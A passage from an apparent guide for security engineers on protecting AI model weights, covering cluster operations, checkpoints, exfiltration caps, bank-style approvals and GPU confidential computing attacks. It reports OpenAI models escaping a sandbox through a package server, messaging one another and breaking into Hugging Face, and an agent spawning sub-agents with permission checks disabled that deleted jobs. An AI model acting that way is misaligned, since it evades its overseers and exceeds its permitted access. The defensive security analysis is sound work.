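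Responsibility for this layer is also unclear when the developer rents the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust problem between the data centre's operator, the model's owner and the users. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, observes that the draft places more weight on the operator's obligations. The developer therefore relies on another company's firmware work and needs some way to verify it.

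### One training job, from login to checkpoint

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a cluster that uses Microsoft's Azure cloud and Kubernetes. Suppose a researcher wants to train a new model on a cluster like it. OpenAI has tightened parts of this setup since, but the steps are typical.

The researcher first logs in through Microsoft's identity service, which looks for unusual logins. Nova DasSarma, then Anthropic's lead systems architect, described this kind of check in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that an alert should go off if all the employees are in San Francisco and someone tries to open files from Omaha. The check applies to the researcher, but the job will continue for weeks after they log out.

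A researcher needs approval from more than one person to reach storage that contains weights, and the permission expires unless someone renews it. However, a training job has to save checkpoints around the clock, so it needs its own credential, which software renews automatically. An intruder on a machine with that credential might be able to use it without anyone's approval.

The researcher then submits the job. Kubernetes checks that the researcher is allowed to start it, and further policies limit what its containers can do. On a cloud system, such policies normally block containers that request direct access to hardware. Training containers need that access to use accelerators and RDMA, so administrators have to make exceptions for the jobs that handle the weights. OpenAI accepts that research sometimes requires exceptions and says that other controls should compensate for them.

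Next, the scheduler assigns several thousand machines. If another team has just used them, a fresh operating system removes most of what that team left behind, but not changes to firmware. Accelerators have their own memory too, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that the next user may be able to read remnants of sensitive data if nothing clears it. On a cluster with a single owner, that could expose a restricted model to employees who have no permission to see it. (Attacks on the chips themselves are a matter for hardware specialists.)

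The job also needs software packages and data. OpenAI's cluster blocks outgoing connections by default and allows only a short list of destinations, a rule familiar to cloud engineers. The allowed destinations are the weak point. In 2026, OpenAI's own models found such a weak point while being trained on hacking tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a score. The models had no internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages.

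According to Nanos and colleagues' timeline, the models attacked this server on May 8, later used it to leave messages for one another, and reached the internet through it on May 26. OpenAI found out on July 4, when the models used the server so heavily that it broke. OpenAI patched it, but the models were using it again four days later, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI had followed standard advice by putting a proxy between its cluster and the internet, but it took nearly two months to notice that the models were misusing it.

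Once training begins, the machines exchange data by RDMA, which ordinary monitoring does not capture. Machines will also fail during training. If each of 50,000 accelerators failed once every five years on average, the cluster would have a failure about every 53 minutes. Training software, like cloud systems, replaces broken machines automatically. But the replacement must receive a share of the weights immediately, so the automation needs broad access, and an attacker's interference could easily pass for a routine fault. Some chips also make arithmetic mistakes without reporting an error, which makes sabotage even harder to distinguish from bad hardware.

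Finally, the job saves a checkpoint. Access policies, encryption and logs work as they do for any cloud storage. But with the training state, which often takes about a dozen bytes per weight, a checkpoint for a trillion-weight model is over ten terabytes, and the cluster writes one repeatedly. An alarm for large transfers would therefore go off constantly unless it was tuned to this job. An intruder could copy a checkpoint, or alter it to change the model without touching the training data, because the job will load the altered version after the next failure. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards don't cover checkpoints well enough, and it recommends treating their storage as a high-privilege system with strong integrity checks. Developers can have the job verify a cryptographic signature before loading, though this takes time with such large checkpoints.

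### What it costs to stop

At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator per hour, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $200,000 an hour, or $4.8 million a day, even when it does no useful work. The developer may also lose ground to rivals during downtime.

The expense changes how security teams apply patches. A web company can update its servers one at a time while the others keep running, and customers won't notice. In a training job, the machines work in sync, so removing one can stall the rest, and updating drivers across the cluster may mean stopping the run. Security teams will be under pressure to wait until the run ends, which could be months away.

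Operators could install patches sooner by using the same software that handles machine failures. Guo and Tomlinson describe software that lets the surviving machines redo only the work that a failed machine lost, without going back to a checkpoint. A job that can survive a machine failure can also survive having a machine taken offline for an update, provided that the old and new versions work together. AMD's *Data Center Design Guide* points out that operators also have to schedule regular maintenance, and they could install patches then. A cloud engineer who wants faster patching may get further by helping to improve fault tolerance than by arguing for more downtime.

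Slow patching also has causes other than idle time. Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July 2026. Only a handful of providers had an automated system for tracking security bulletins, and the others mostly patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. One shared cluster ran software that was at least two years out of date. Most of the 32 clusters were small test clusters rather than the ones frontier developers rent, but the same companies compete for frontier contracts.

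Incident response involves harder choices. The conventional procedure is to isolate an infected server, preserve the evidence and restore from a clean backup. On a cluster, isolating a server can stop the training run, and the clean backup is the last checkpoint from before the intrusion. If the intruder got in three weeks ago, restoring that checkpoint would throw away about $100 million of work at the price above. That loss could tempt an incident commander to conclude that the intruder changed nothing. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends written plans for weight theft, altered checkpoints and sabotaged training data, with allowance for intruders who stay hidden for a long time and for slow recovery.

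OpenAI had to make this choice. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company fairly quickly restored a limited way of running code, then reviewed the other workloads one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On August 18, many workloads and its largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold.

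OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays" without giving a figure. It slowed down partly because of concerns about an upcoming model's alignment and hacking ability, so the episode doesn't show how much expense and delay a breach alone would cause. But it shows that a frontier developer will interrupt training when the danger seems great enough.

OpenAI also decided in advance who would stop a run next time. If its monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an alert. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it covers. Few cloud security teams would get permission to add that much overhead for monitoring, or to halt their company's main project on an unconfirmed alert.

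### Engineers who have made the move

Jason Clinton is the best-known example. According to Databricks' speaker biography *Jason Clinton*, he became Anthropic's first security chief in April 2023 after more than a decade at Google. In his last job there, he led infrastructure security for the Chrome browser, focusing on persistent, highly skilled attackers. At Anthropic, his responsibilities also included physical security, compliance and corporate IT.

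Clinton inherited very little. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, said in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that the team had once been two people working part time. By the time of the talk, Clinton led a few dozen people and had run a reading group to train security engineers. Anthropic later hired Vitaly Gudanets as security chief, with Clinton as deputy. According to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*, Gudanets came from Netflix and had also spent over a decade at Google.

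These careers suggest that Anthropic values experience at very large technology companies, but they are weak evidence of how much an ordinary cloud engineer would have to learn. Google designs its own servers and accelerators, so its security staff can learn about firmware and custom hardware from colleagues. Neither man's biography includes what he found unfamiliar.

DasSarma's route is more relevant to someone in a less senior role. She had been a system administrator for university research teams and then a data engineer. At Anthropic she was responsible for both security and the computing clusters, which one person could still manage in 2022. In the 80,000 Hours interview that year, she described the difficulties of running experiments at scale as "more traditional software engineering problems".

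Anthropic has since divided the work, according to *Team Pillars*, its undated guide for job candidates. An infrastructure security team handles access management, segmentation, Kubernetes permissions and outgoing network traffic, while a separate hardware group covers management controllers, switches and firmware. A cloud engineer could therefore start on the infrastructure team with existing skills and learn about the lower layers from the hardware group. Under the guide, the infrastructure team should never block new computing capacity, and the hardware group has to add its controls without affecting training performance.

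## Handling model weights with enterprise and banking controls

Every checkpoint is a complete copy of the model, and after release more copies go to research teams, serving machines and cloud partners. Corporate IT departments and banks have long controlled access to things worth stealing, and their first step here would be to list the copies and who needs each one.

### Where the copies are

| Copy | Why it exists | Who or what needs it |
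|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory in the training cluster | The job is still changing the weights | The job, and engineers who debug a failing run |
| Checkpoints in storage | Recovery after a failure | The job, the software that restarts it, and researchers who compare versions |
| Research copies | Testing, further training, and study of the model's inner workings | Researchers and their programs |
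| Store of finished models | Master copies for release | Release software and a few engineers |
| Memory and disks of serving machines | Answering customers | The inference service |
| Cloud partners' data centres | Serving customers through the partner | The inference service, and any partner staff who administer the machines |
| Backups and retired drives | Disaster recovery, or nobody has wiped them yet | Storage administrators |

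The cloud row alone can cover several companies. In February 2026, Anthropic served its main models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. It also had a version for national security customers in Amazon's clouds for secret and top secret work.

Thiergart and colleagues name four kinds of work that require direct access to model weights: training, inference, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model computes its answers). Programs do most of the training and inference. Nearly everyone at the company who doesn't do this work, including most people who use the model all day, needs only the model's answers. Corporate security teams use the term "least privilege" for giving each person or program only the access the job requires.

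### Safeguards that transfer

Anyone who has worked in payments will recognise Anthropic's controls on access to model weights. In the system Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason for the request, and a second person has to approve it at the time. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic was already introducing two-party controls in July 2023, according to its *Frontier Model Security*, which also proposed that AI developers cooperate with government as financial companies do.

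Two other controls limit what a thief can do with a stolen login. Anthropic requires privileged cloud accounts to authenticate again every hour, and it rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.

Banks also separate duties, so the employee who adds a payee can't pay it, and someone else reconciles the accounts. This is harder to copy at an AI developer because most access to weights comes from programs, such as training jobs, that can't wait for a colleague's approval. The second person has to approve the program's code instead. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code and a cryptographic signature on each change, and it uses Claude to help review routine changes. Someone from a bank might question how independent that review is if Claude also wrote the change, since the author and the reviewer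 may have the same blind spots.

The way banks protect cryptographic keys also works well for stored copies of model weights. Banks keep important keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that use a key on request without revealing it. A developer can encrypt each checkpoint with a separate key, then encrypt those keys with a master key that never leaves the module. A server can then load a checkpoint only after the module decrypts that checkpoint's key, so the developer can enforce access rules and record requests in one place. Destroying a checkpoint's key also makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including any forgotten on a retired drive.

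Banks often protect their most sensitive keys with split knowledge, in which several custodians each hold part of a key and nobody can use it alone. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for either split knowledge or approval by several people, and at least one of them must come from the most heavily vetted tier of staff.

Model weights can't be protected in the same way as a bank's payment keys while the model is running. A payment key can stay inside a hardware security module because signing a payment takes only a little arithmetic on a short message. Running a model takes far more arithmetic, so the weights have to be in the accelerators, which normally hold them unencrypted unless the hardware has special protection.

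Audit trails transfer too, but only if they cover everyone. ai.rud.is recounts an incident from the August Risk Report in which an Anthropic employee, whose AI use wasn't being logged, gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic noticed only because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to check.

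A bank's auditors would treat the missing record as a serious failure even if the agent had done no damage. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. In its roadmap, Anthropic aims to have central records of all critical AI development work by January 2027 and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

### A large payment and a weight transfer

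The right-hand column below gives a plausible procedure for a developer sending a finished model to a cloud partner. It combines controls that Anthropic has disclosed with the kind of key handling and log reviews a bank would use, and does not describe any particular company's procedure.

| Step | Large bank payment | Weight transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A clerk enters the payee, amount and reason | An engineer enters the model version, destination and reason |
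| Identity | The clerk logs in with a smart card | The engineer uses a physical security key on a company-managed device |
| Automatic checks | Software checks the clerk's payment limit and screens the payee against sanctions lists | Software checks that the destination is an approved storage location and that the request comes from an approved network |
| Second person | A colleague compares the payment with the invoice | A colleague compares the request with the release plan |
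| Release | A hardware security module signs the payment message | A hardware security module unlocks the file's key for the destination |
| Expiry | The approval covers one payment | The permission ends after a set time |
| Review | Another team reconciles the accounts | Another team compares the logs with the list of approved copies |

The first six steps correspond closely, although payment limits are less useful for weights. A bank may let a junior clerk send $10,000 but not $10 million. Weights have no equivalent small amount, because a model normally needs all of them to work.

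The review step differs most. When money leaves a bank, the balance falls, so even a fraudulent payment that fooled everyone should show up when another team reconciles the accounts. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so there is no such discrepancy to find. Reviewers can look for log entries without a matching approval, but that won't reveal a theft that was never logged.

The two procedures also differ in whom they are meant to stop. Banks require a second approver largely because a clerk with legitimate access might be dishonest, and regulators expect a bank's controls to be adequate against such a clerk. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't cover theft by "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That includes everyone entitled to use the approval system for those machines. The second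 approver still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its protections would be enough.

### A cap on outgoing data

Copying model weights doesn't create a shortfall, as stealing money from a bank would, but it takes time. A developer can make it take much longer by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

A one-terabyte model with a trillion parameters (weights) is 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a common speed for a data-centre link, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

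A thief could shorten this by compressing the file. Ordinary compression software achieves little because weights look almost random, but storing each weight less precisely, in two bits instead of eight, would shrink the file to a quarter of its size and cut the 93 days to about 23. The stolen model would probably perform noticeably worse, but a thief might accept that.

The hardware cap that Thiergart and colleagues require should hold even if an intruder has taken over the computers inside without setting off an alarm. Anthropic's version was preliminary in May 2025. It was the only main ASL-3 control that Anthropic singled out as experimental, and the company described many of the others as established practice elsewhere. Anthropic also benefited from having to find out first what data was leaving its systems and why. Network engineers at banks and other large companies do similar surveys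 before they tighten a firewall.

The cap is the main reason to think weights are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report drawing on interviews and input from 21 experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size, since an employee could memorize an algorithm but not a terabyte of numbers.

But IAPS also concludes that AI data centres aren't on track to be secure against advanced state attackers, and it lists weight theft among the neglected attack techniques. It notes that Chinese state hacking groups have stayed hidden in critical US networks for months or even years. An intruder who can stay hidden that long could wait 93 days for a transfer to finish, so the cap must be paired with monitoring that is likely to detect the transfer before then.

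### Answers use the same channel

A developer could slow theft further by lowering the cap, but the model's answers have to leave through the same channel. Text needs little bandwidth, though. At about four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for roughly 600 people each receiving 50 tokens per second.

A service with a million simultaneous users, each receiving 1.6 kilobits per second, would need 1.6 gigabits per second of outbound bandwidth. At that total rate, a terabyte of weights could leave in 83 minutes, so a single cap for the whole service would be of little use.

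The developer could instead divide the service into 1,000 groups of machines, each with its own copy of the weights and a cap of 1.6 megabits per second. Stealing the model from one group would then take 58 days, but an intruder in ten groups could copy a tenth of the weights from each and finish in less than six. These times assume that the thief uses the entire channel, which would cut off customers and reveal the theft. A more careful thief would use only the spare capacity, which would take longer, though much of the channel may be free at night.

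The thief could also hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. Thiergart and colleagues recommend monitoring for hidden data and tracking how much bandwidth each use consumes. They also suggest sending out less data, for instance by removing the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

Another possible defence is a prototype that Anthropic built to detect tampering with models. It checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. In principle, this could also make smuggling harder, because an answer containing hidden data might not match what the model would have produced.

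### What the cap doesn't stop

Small secrets pass through the cap almost immediately. At 1 megabit per second, a 32-byte encryption key takes less than a millisecond and a 1-megabyte document about training methods takes eight seconds. The cap also doesn't stop a customer from copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, since customers are supposed to receive those answers.

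A limit on data leaving through the main network may not cover the other routes out of a building. IAPS lists three routes: the main network, the separate management network, and covert channels. If the management network has no limit, a thief with access to it can bypass the limit on the main network. A terabyte also fits on a portable drive, so the developer has to search people and equipment leaving the site and destroy old disks.

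The cap slows legitimate transfers too. At 1 megabit per second, the developer would also need 93 days to move a finished model from the training cluster to the serving machines. The SL5 draft requires anything that exceeds the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. People who have organised cash deliveries for a bank would know how to do this, with sealed containers, two couriers and a signature at each handover.

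A developer that doesn't want to use couriers can make an exception to the cap, ideally with two-person approval for each transfer. The cap makes large transfers rare enough for the approvers to check one at a time. But every exception is a route an attacker can try to use. In 2025, Anthropic said its next steps included reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

### What developers disclose

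Anthropic has published more than most companies would about its internal security. In May 2025, it reported that it had added more than 100 controls to meet ASL-3 and that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. Its two 2026 Risk Reports list the ten main controls on weights.

These reports describe which safeguards exist but give little information about how well they work. Anthropic claims that its bandwidth controls make large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable", which is weaker than the SL5 draft's aim of making it infeasible, and Anthropic doesn't publish the rate it allows. The August report also redacts caveats on six of the ten controls, and ai.rud.is points out that readers can't tell which six. There are good reasons to withhold details that would help attackers plan, but without them outsiders can't tell whether a theft would take minutes or months.

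The reports also do not settle whether protection should increase with a model's abilities. thezvi objects that Anthropic still uses only ASL-3 precautions even though the theft of its unreleased Model 2 would be "extremely bad".

OpenAI's 2024 account of its research cluster describes some of the same safeguards, such as shared approval and expiring permissions, so someone who has run these controls at one company could probably run them at another.

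The developer will find it hardest to vouch for the security of copies held by cloud partners. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an online forum, argues that model weights are at most as secure as the companies that provide the computing power. It concludes that Anthropic probably doesn't meet its own policy's requirement to be robust against corporate spies at those companies.

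Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval before anyone deploys a model. A bank's supplier-risk team would recognise the list and ask for evidence that each partner complies. The post's argument is strongest for running copies, because a partner controls the machines that hold the unencrypted weights, and weaker for stored copies if the developer keeps the encryption keys.

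### Why researchers resist strict rules

Strict rules cause little disruption when a program does the same thing every day, as an inference service does. They disrupt research more because researchers often don't know in the morning what they will need by the afternoon.

If 100 researchers each needed five approvals a day and each approval took a colleague five minutes, approvers would spend about 42 hours a day on them, and the researchers would lose more time waiting. People under that pressure tend to approve everything, and a second approver who does that adds little protection. Banks have the same problem with high-volume payments, so they usually reserve careful manual checks for large or unusual ones.

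The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues controls what can run near the weights instead of requiring approval for each use. It allows only tested and signed code in the enclaves that hold the weights, and it bans interactive coding there. A researcher used to changing a line and rerunning the program a minute later would have to wait for testing and signing each time. The draft allows faster experiments in the wider secure network, but without direct access to the weights.

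Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token, and these can be too large to send out of an enclave with limited outbound bandwidth. A model with 100 layers that each produce 16,000 two-byte numbers would generate 3.2 megabytes of activations per token, compared with about four bytes for the token itself. At 1 megabit per second, exporting the activations for one token would take about 26 seconds. The practical solution is to run the analysis inside the enclave and send out only the results, so the researchers' code has to be tested and signed.

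A developer could also let researchers use the weights without being able to copy them. Researchers would send requests to an internal service that runs the model, returns selected activations or trains it on a given dataset. This would suit routine work, but someone with a new idea may need an operation that the service doesn't offer, and would have to wait for an engineer to add it.

Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its old roadmap targets, includes a proposed trial of this arrangement for all work with its models, even training. The company listed the trial as a candidate in February 2026 but in April chose two other projects, one of which became the prototype isolated environments. By October, Anthropic had started putting some of that project's controls into production, but its public roadmap included no figure for the lost productivity.

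## From hardware security and confidential computing to AI accelerators

Two-person approval and encrypted storage protect model weights until an accelerator loads them. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can then access them. Confidential computing reduces this risk by enforcing access rules in the chips, even against the machine's administrator. Engineers who have worked on phones, payment cards or server firmware already know most of the components it uses.

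### Roots of trust, secure boot and attestation

A hardware root of trust is the small part of a chip that everything else has to trust, because nothing beneath it can check it. On an Nvidia GPU, it includes a unique secret key that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip can sign messages with this key, but outside software cannot read the key.

In secure boot, the first code to run checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of firmware before starting it, that piece checks the one after, and so on. If an attacker alters any piece, its signature no longer matches and the chip won't run it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) traced this sequence on Nvidia's H100, where a small security processor starts first and then checks the firmware for the processor that manages the rest of the GPU.

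A trusted execution environment is an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. On server CPUs, it is usually a confidential virtual machine. Cloud providers run many virtual machines on one server, and the program that manages them, the hypervisor, can normally read all their memory. With Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the CPU encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets.

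Attestation lets a remote party check that all of this is in place. As the system starts, the hardware records a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads. It signs a report of these fingerprints with a key that traces back to the root of trust, and the remote party compares them with known-good values. A valid report shows which chip and software are running, but the software may still have flaws.

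### How weights enter and leave a GPU

Suppose a developer wants to run a model on a rented server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describe the main steps:

1. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key elsewhere.
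2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. Nvidia's driver inside it agrees on a secret session key with each GPU, using an exchange that doesn't reveal the key to an eavesdropper.
3. The CPU and the GPUs produce signed attestation reports, and a verification service compares them with known-good values.
4. If the reports pass, the developer releases the decryption key to the virtual machine.
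5. Software in the virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with the session key, and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the GPU can also reach.
6. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into its own protected memory. It can now run the model, and Blackwell encrypts whatever the eight GPUs send each other.
7. When the job ends, the system clears the GPU's state and destroys the session keys.

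The encryption in step 5 uses a number that changes with every message, so identical data looks different each time it crosses to the GPU, and the GPU rejects a message that someone has recorded and replayed.

Step 5 also shows a limit of the design. The weights are unencrypted inside the virtual machine before they reach a GPU, so the developer has to trust the CPU as well as the GPU.

### Where Blackwell falls short of SL5

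The SL5 draft asks for more than this:

| What the SL5 draft requires | What Blackwell offers |
|---|---|
| The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and the host computer can't override it | Isolation that depends on the CPU's trusted environment |
| Encrypted links between chips | Encrypted links among up to eight GPUs |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | Protection against "basic" physical attacks only |
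| Only signed firmware runs | The same |
| Only signed workload code runs, and nobody can chain approved operations to leak data | Code checks that depend on the CPU's trusted environment, with no defence against chaining |
| Continuous attestation, with logs that reveal tampering | Attestation that typically happens once, at startup |

The two designs differ mainly in how much they rely on the CPU. In the draft's design, data stays encrypted until it reaches the accelerator. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and encrypts the results before restoring access. An attacker who compromised the CPU would then see only encrypted data. On current Nvidia systems, the virtual machine holds the sensitive data before the GPU does and has full privileges to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the virtual machine also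 undermines the GPU's protection, and they cite a dozen papers on flaws in the Intel and AMD systems.

Thiergart and colleagues also write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Nvidia's model differs slightly. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic" physical attacks, such as those using interposers, devices inserted between two components to record the traffic, but exclude "sophisticated" ones. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening a chip's package to probe the connections inside, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That would deter most criminals, but a state could afford to destroy many GPUs.

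Published accounts differ on whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption among Blackwell's improvements over the H100. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, write that the memory has only a firewall, which blocks access without encrypting the contents. They rely partly on Gu and colleagues' study of the older H100 and partly on their own finding that a newer B300 computes at almost the same speed with protection on. That finding is weak evidence against encryption, because dedicated circuits can encrypt memory with little delay. A developer worried about physical attack should get a written answer from Nvidia.

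Yin and Wang found another gap in the links between GPUs. A program on the host decides which GPUs can reach each other through the server's switches. The customer can check that the links are healthy but can't verify that program or the routes it sets, so they still have to trust the server's operator for this part.

### An attack on the memory bus

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack that uses an interposer between a server's CPU and its memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000.

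Unlike the encryption of GPU traffic, which changes with every message, Intel and AMD's encryption of main memory is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers used these repeated ciphertexts to recover secret keys from both companies' trusted environments, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines.

An attacker with an attestation key can forge the report in step 3. The researchers used stolen keys to pass Nvidia's attestation while running GPU workloads with no protection. A developer who relied on that report would then send the attacker the decryption key in step 4. The attacker doesn't have to break the GPU itself, which supports the SL5 draft's objection to relying on the CPU. Nvidia's protection therefore failed against a type of device that its own white paper had listed as in scope two months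 earlier.

The attack requires physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek. In a developer's own guarded building, an intruder would have to get past the locks and the two-person rule. On rented machines, the provider's technicians already have access, and they are among the people confidential computing is supposed to protect against.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media, and a software patch would be unlikely to solve the problem. To make identical data look different each time, the CPU would have to track an extra changing value for each block of memory, which takes up space and slows every access. Developers therefore have to compensate with guards, sealed equipment and inspections.

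### Flipping bits in a model

GPUHammer, an attack that University of Toronto researchers published in July 2025, damages a model instead of stealing it. It builds on an older attack called Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows. The Toronto team flipped eight bits this way on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card. The attacker needs no special equipment and only has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim.

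Flipping a single bit cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. Computers store each weight in a form of scientific notation, so changing a bit in the exponent can make a 16-bit weight 65,536 times larger. The huge weight then dominates the rest of the calculation.

Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits so the memory can repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, this slowed AI workloads by up to 10% and used 6.25% of the memory. The risk to frontier developers looks small at present. The researchers found no flips on the older A100 data-centre GPU, Nvidia's current data-centre GPUs have error correction on by default, and developers rarely share a GPU with strangers. But a chip engineer would recognise the general problem, because memory cells disturb each other more easily as manufacturers keep packing them closer together.

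### Newer hardware

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which the company says is in full production, extends the trusted environment from one server to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia says the system encrypts the links among GPUs, between CPUs and GPUs, and to other devices. Attestation also covers the network cards and the running workload, and it can work without an internet connection. Offline attestation is necessary at SL5, which bans external connections, so a machine can't contact Nvidia's online service.

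The rack removes much of the eight-GPU limit but still depends on the CPU. Nvidia has put the CPUs and GPUs in one trusted area, whereas the SL5 draft calls for the accelerator to protect itself from the CPU. The technologies Nvidia lists for the rack protect the connections between chips rather than the chips from tampering. The Toronto and TEE.fail teams didn't test this hardware, so their results may not apply to it.

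On Intel servers, the main improvement is TDX Connect, which replaces the bounce buffer with an encrypted link that lets an approved GPU read and write the virtual machine's memory directly. In *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*, AnandP reported that many of Intel's Xeon 6 chips supported it and expected the surrounding software later in 2025. The software has taken longer. In March 2026, Xu proposed the necessary Linux changes in *PCI/TSM* and called the target, version 7.1, "quite aggressive". Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's smaller Rubin NVL8 system, which uses Xeon 6, protects the path to the GPU with an encrypted bounce buffer.

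TDX Connect also had some early security flaws, which Intel (2025) disclosed in December and rated low severity. Even a flawless version wouldn't stop TEE.fail, which reads the CPU's memory rather than the link to the GPU.

### The cost in speed

Encryption hardly slows the calculations themselves, though hardware engineers often expect it to. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's computation, at 99.8% of normal speed. Most of the delay occurs where the CPU and GPU communicate.

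In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that protection raises the delay from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds each time the CPU gives the GPU a piece of work. These delays added up in their test program, which imitated a language model producing text. Each step required about 181 pieces of work and took 2.4 times as long with protection. When they recorded the whole sequence so that the CPU could start it with one command, the slowdown fell to 4%.

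The reported loss of throughput from confidential computing varies with the software. Asad and Grunseid found that well-configured inference loses 1 to 3% of its throughput, while standard setups lose 30 to 40%. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13 to 27% on most of their busy workloads, and changing one scheduling setting recovered more than half the loss on one model. In NVIDIA's own tests, throughput fell by 1 to 7.5%. Adapting the software removes most of the loss, which helps explain why these results differ.

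Confidential computing slows training more because the GPUs exchange data at every step. Asad and Grunseid report a 10 to 13% loss on eight GPUs. If that rate held for 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each, the loss would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000 a day. They didn't measure jobs across several servers, where traffic has to leave the protected links, so the loss for a frontier training run is unknown.

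Nvidia turns off the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing, but engineers depend on those counters to speed up training. Nvidia also offers a development mode that leaves them on, so a security team could set aside some machines for tuning with weights that don't need protection.

### What hardware specialists would do

Chaver and 80,000 Hours both say hardware skills are in short supply. The SL5 requirements and the published attacks suggest what people from different parts of the profession would work on.

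Firmware engineers would review the code that accelerators and network cards run at startup, and maintain the known-good values for attestation. They will be used to updates, but not at a scale where one mistake could make thousands of healthy accelerators fail attestation and stop a training run. This could happen because each update changes the known-good values. The engineers also can't read most of the code. Gu and colleagues had to work out the H100's design by intercepting messages between the driver and the chip, and even then couldn't tell which of two processors handles attestation, because an Nvidia talk named one and Nvidia's patents named the other.

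Chip designers could build the memory isolation that Blackwell lacks. The SL5 draft warns that such features take years and must be in the design before manufacturing begins, so most of the jobs are probably at chip makers or at developers with their own chips, such as Google. Other developers still need a few people who can negotiate requirements with a supplier and test a sample of each delivery. These testers would try to read protected memory from the host and load unsigned firmware, and would check that attestation reports are valid.

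People who have designed smartcards or payment terminals have an unusual advantage, because their products have to protect secrets while in an attacker's hands. A payment terminal may contain a fine mesh of wires around its secure parts and erase its keys if someone cuts one. It is hard to wrap an accelerator in the same way because it has to shed so much heat. The B300s in Nvidia's tests had a power limit of 1,100 watts each. False alarms also matter more in a large cluster. If each of 100,000 accelerators wrongly erased its keys once in ten years, the cluster would have about 27 such failures a day.

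Side-channel specialists study how secrets leak through a device's power use, timing or radio emissions. With accelerators, they should probably look first at the keys. As with the bandwidth cap, a leak far too slow to reveal the weights could still reveal a key that unlocks them. The SL5 draft also requires shielded racks that cut emissions to a ten-billionth of their power across a wide range of frequencies, partly because an advanced model might vary the emissions to send messages out.

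Applied cryptographers would design the service that releases keys after attestation, and decide what it should do if an attestation key leaks. They would also have to work with encryption built into the hardware, because encrypting the traffic between GPUs in software would take too many CPU cores. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, one CPU core could encrypt about 14 gigabytes per second. Each Rubin GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes per second with neighbouring GPUs, so encrypting its traffic would take about 260 such cores.

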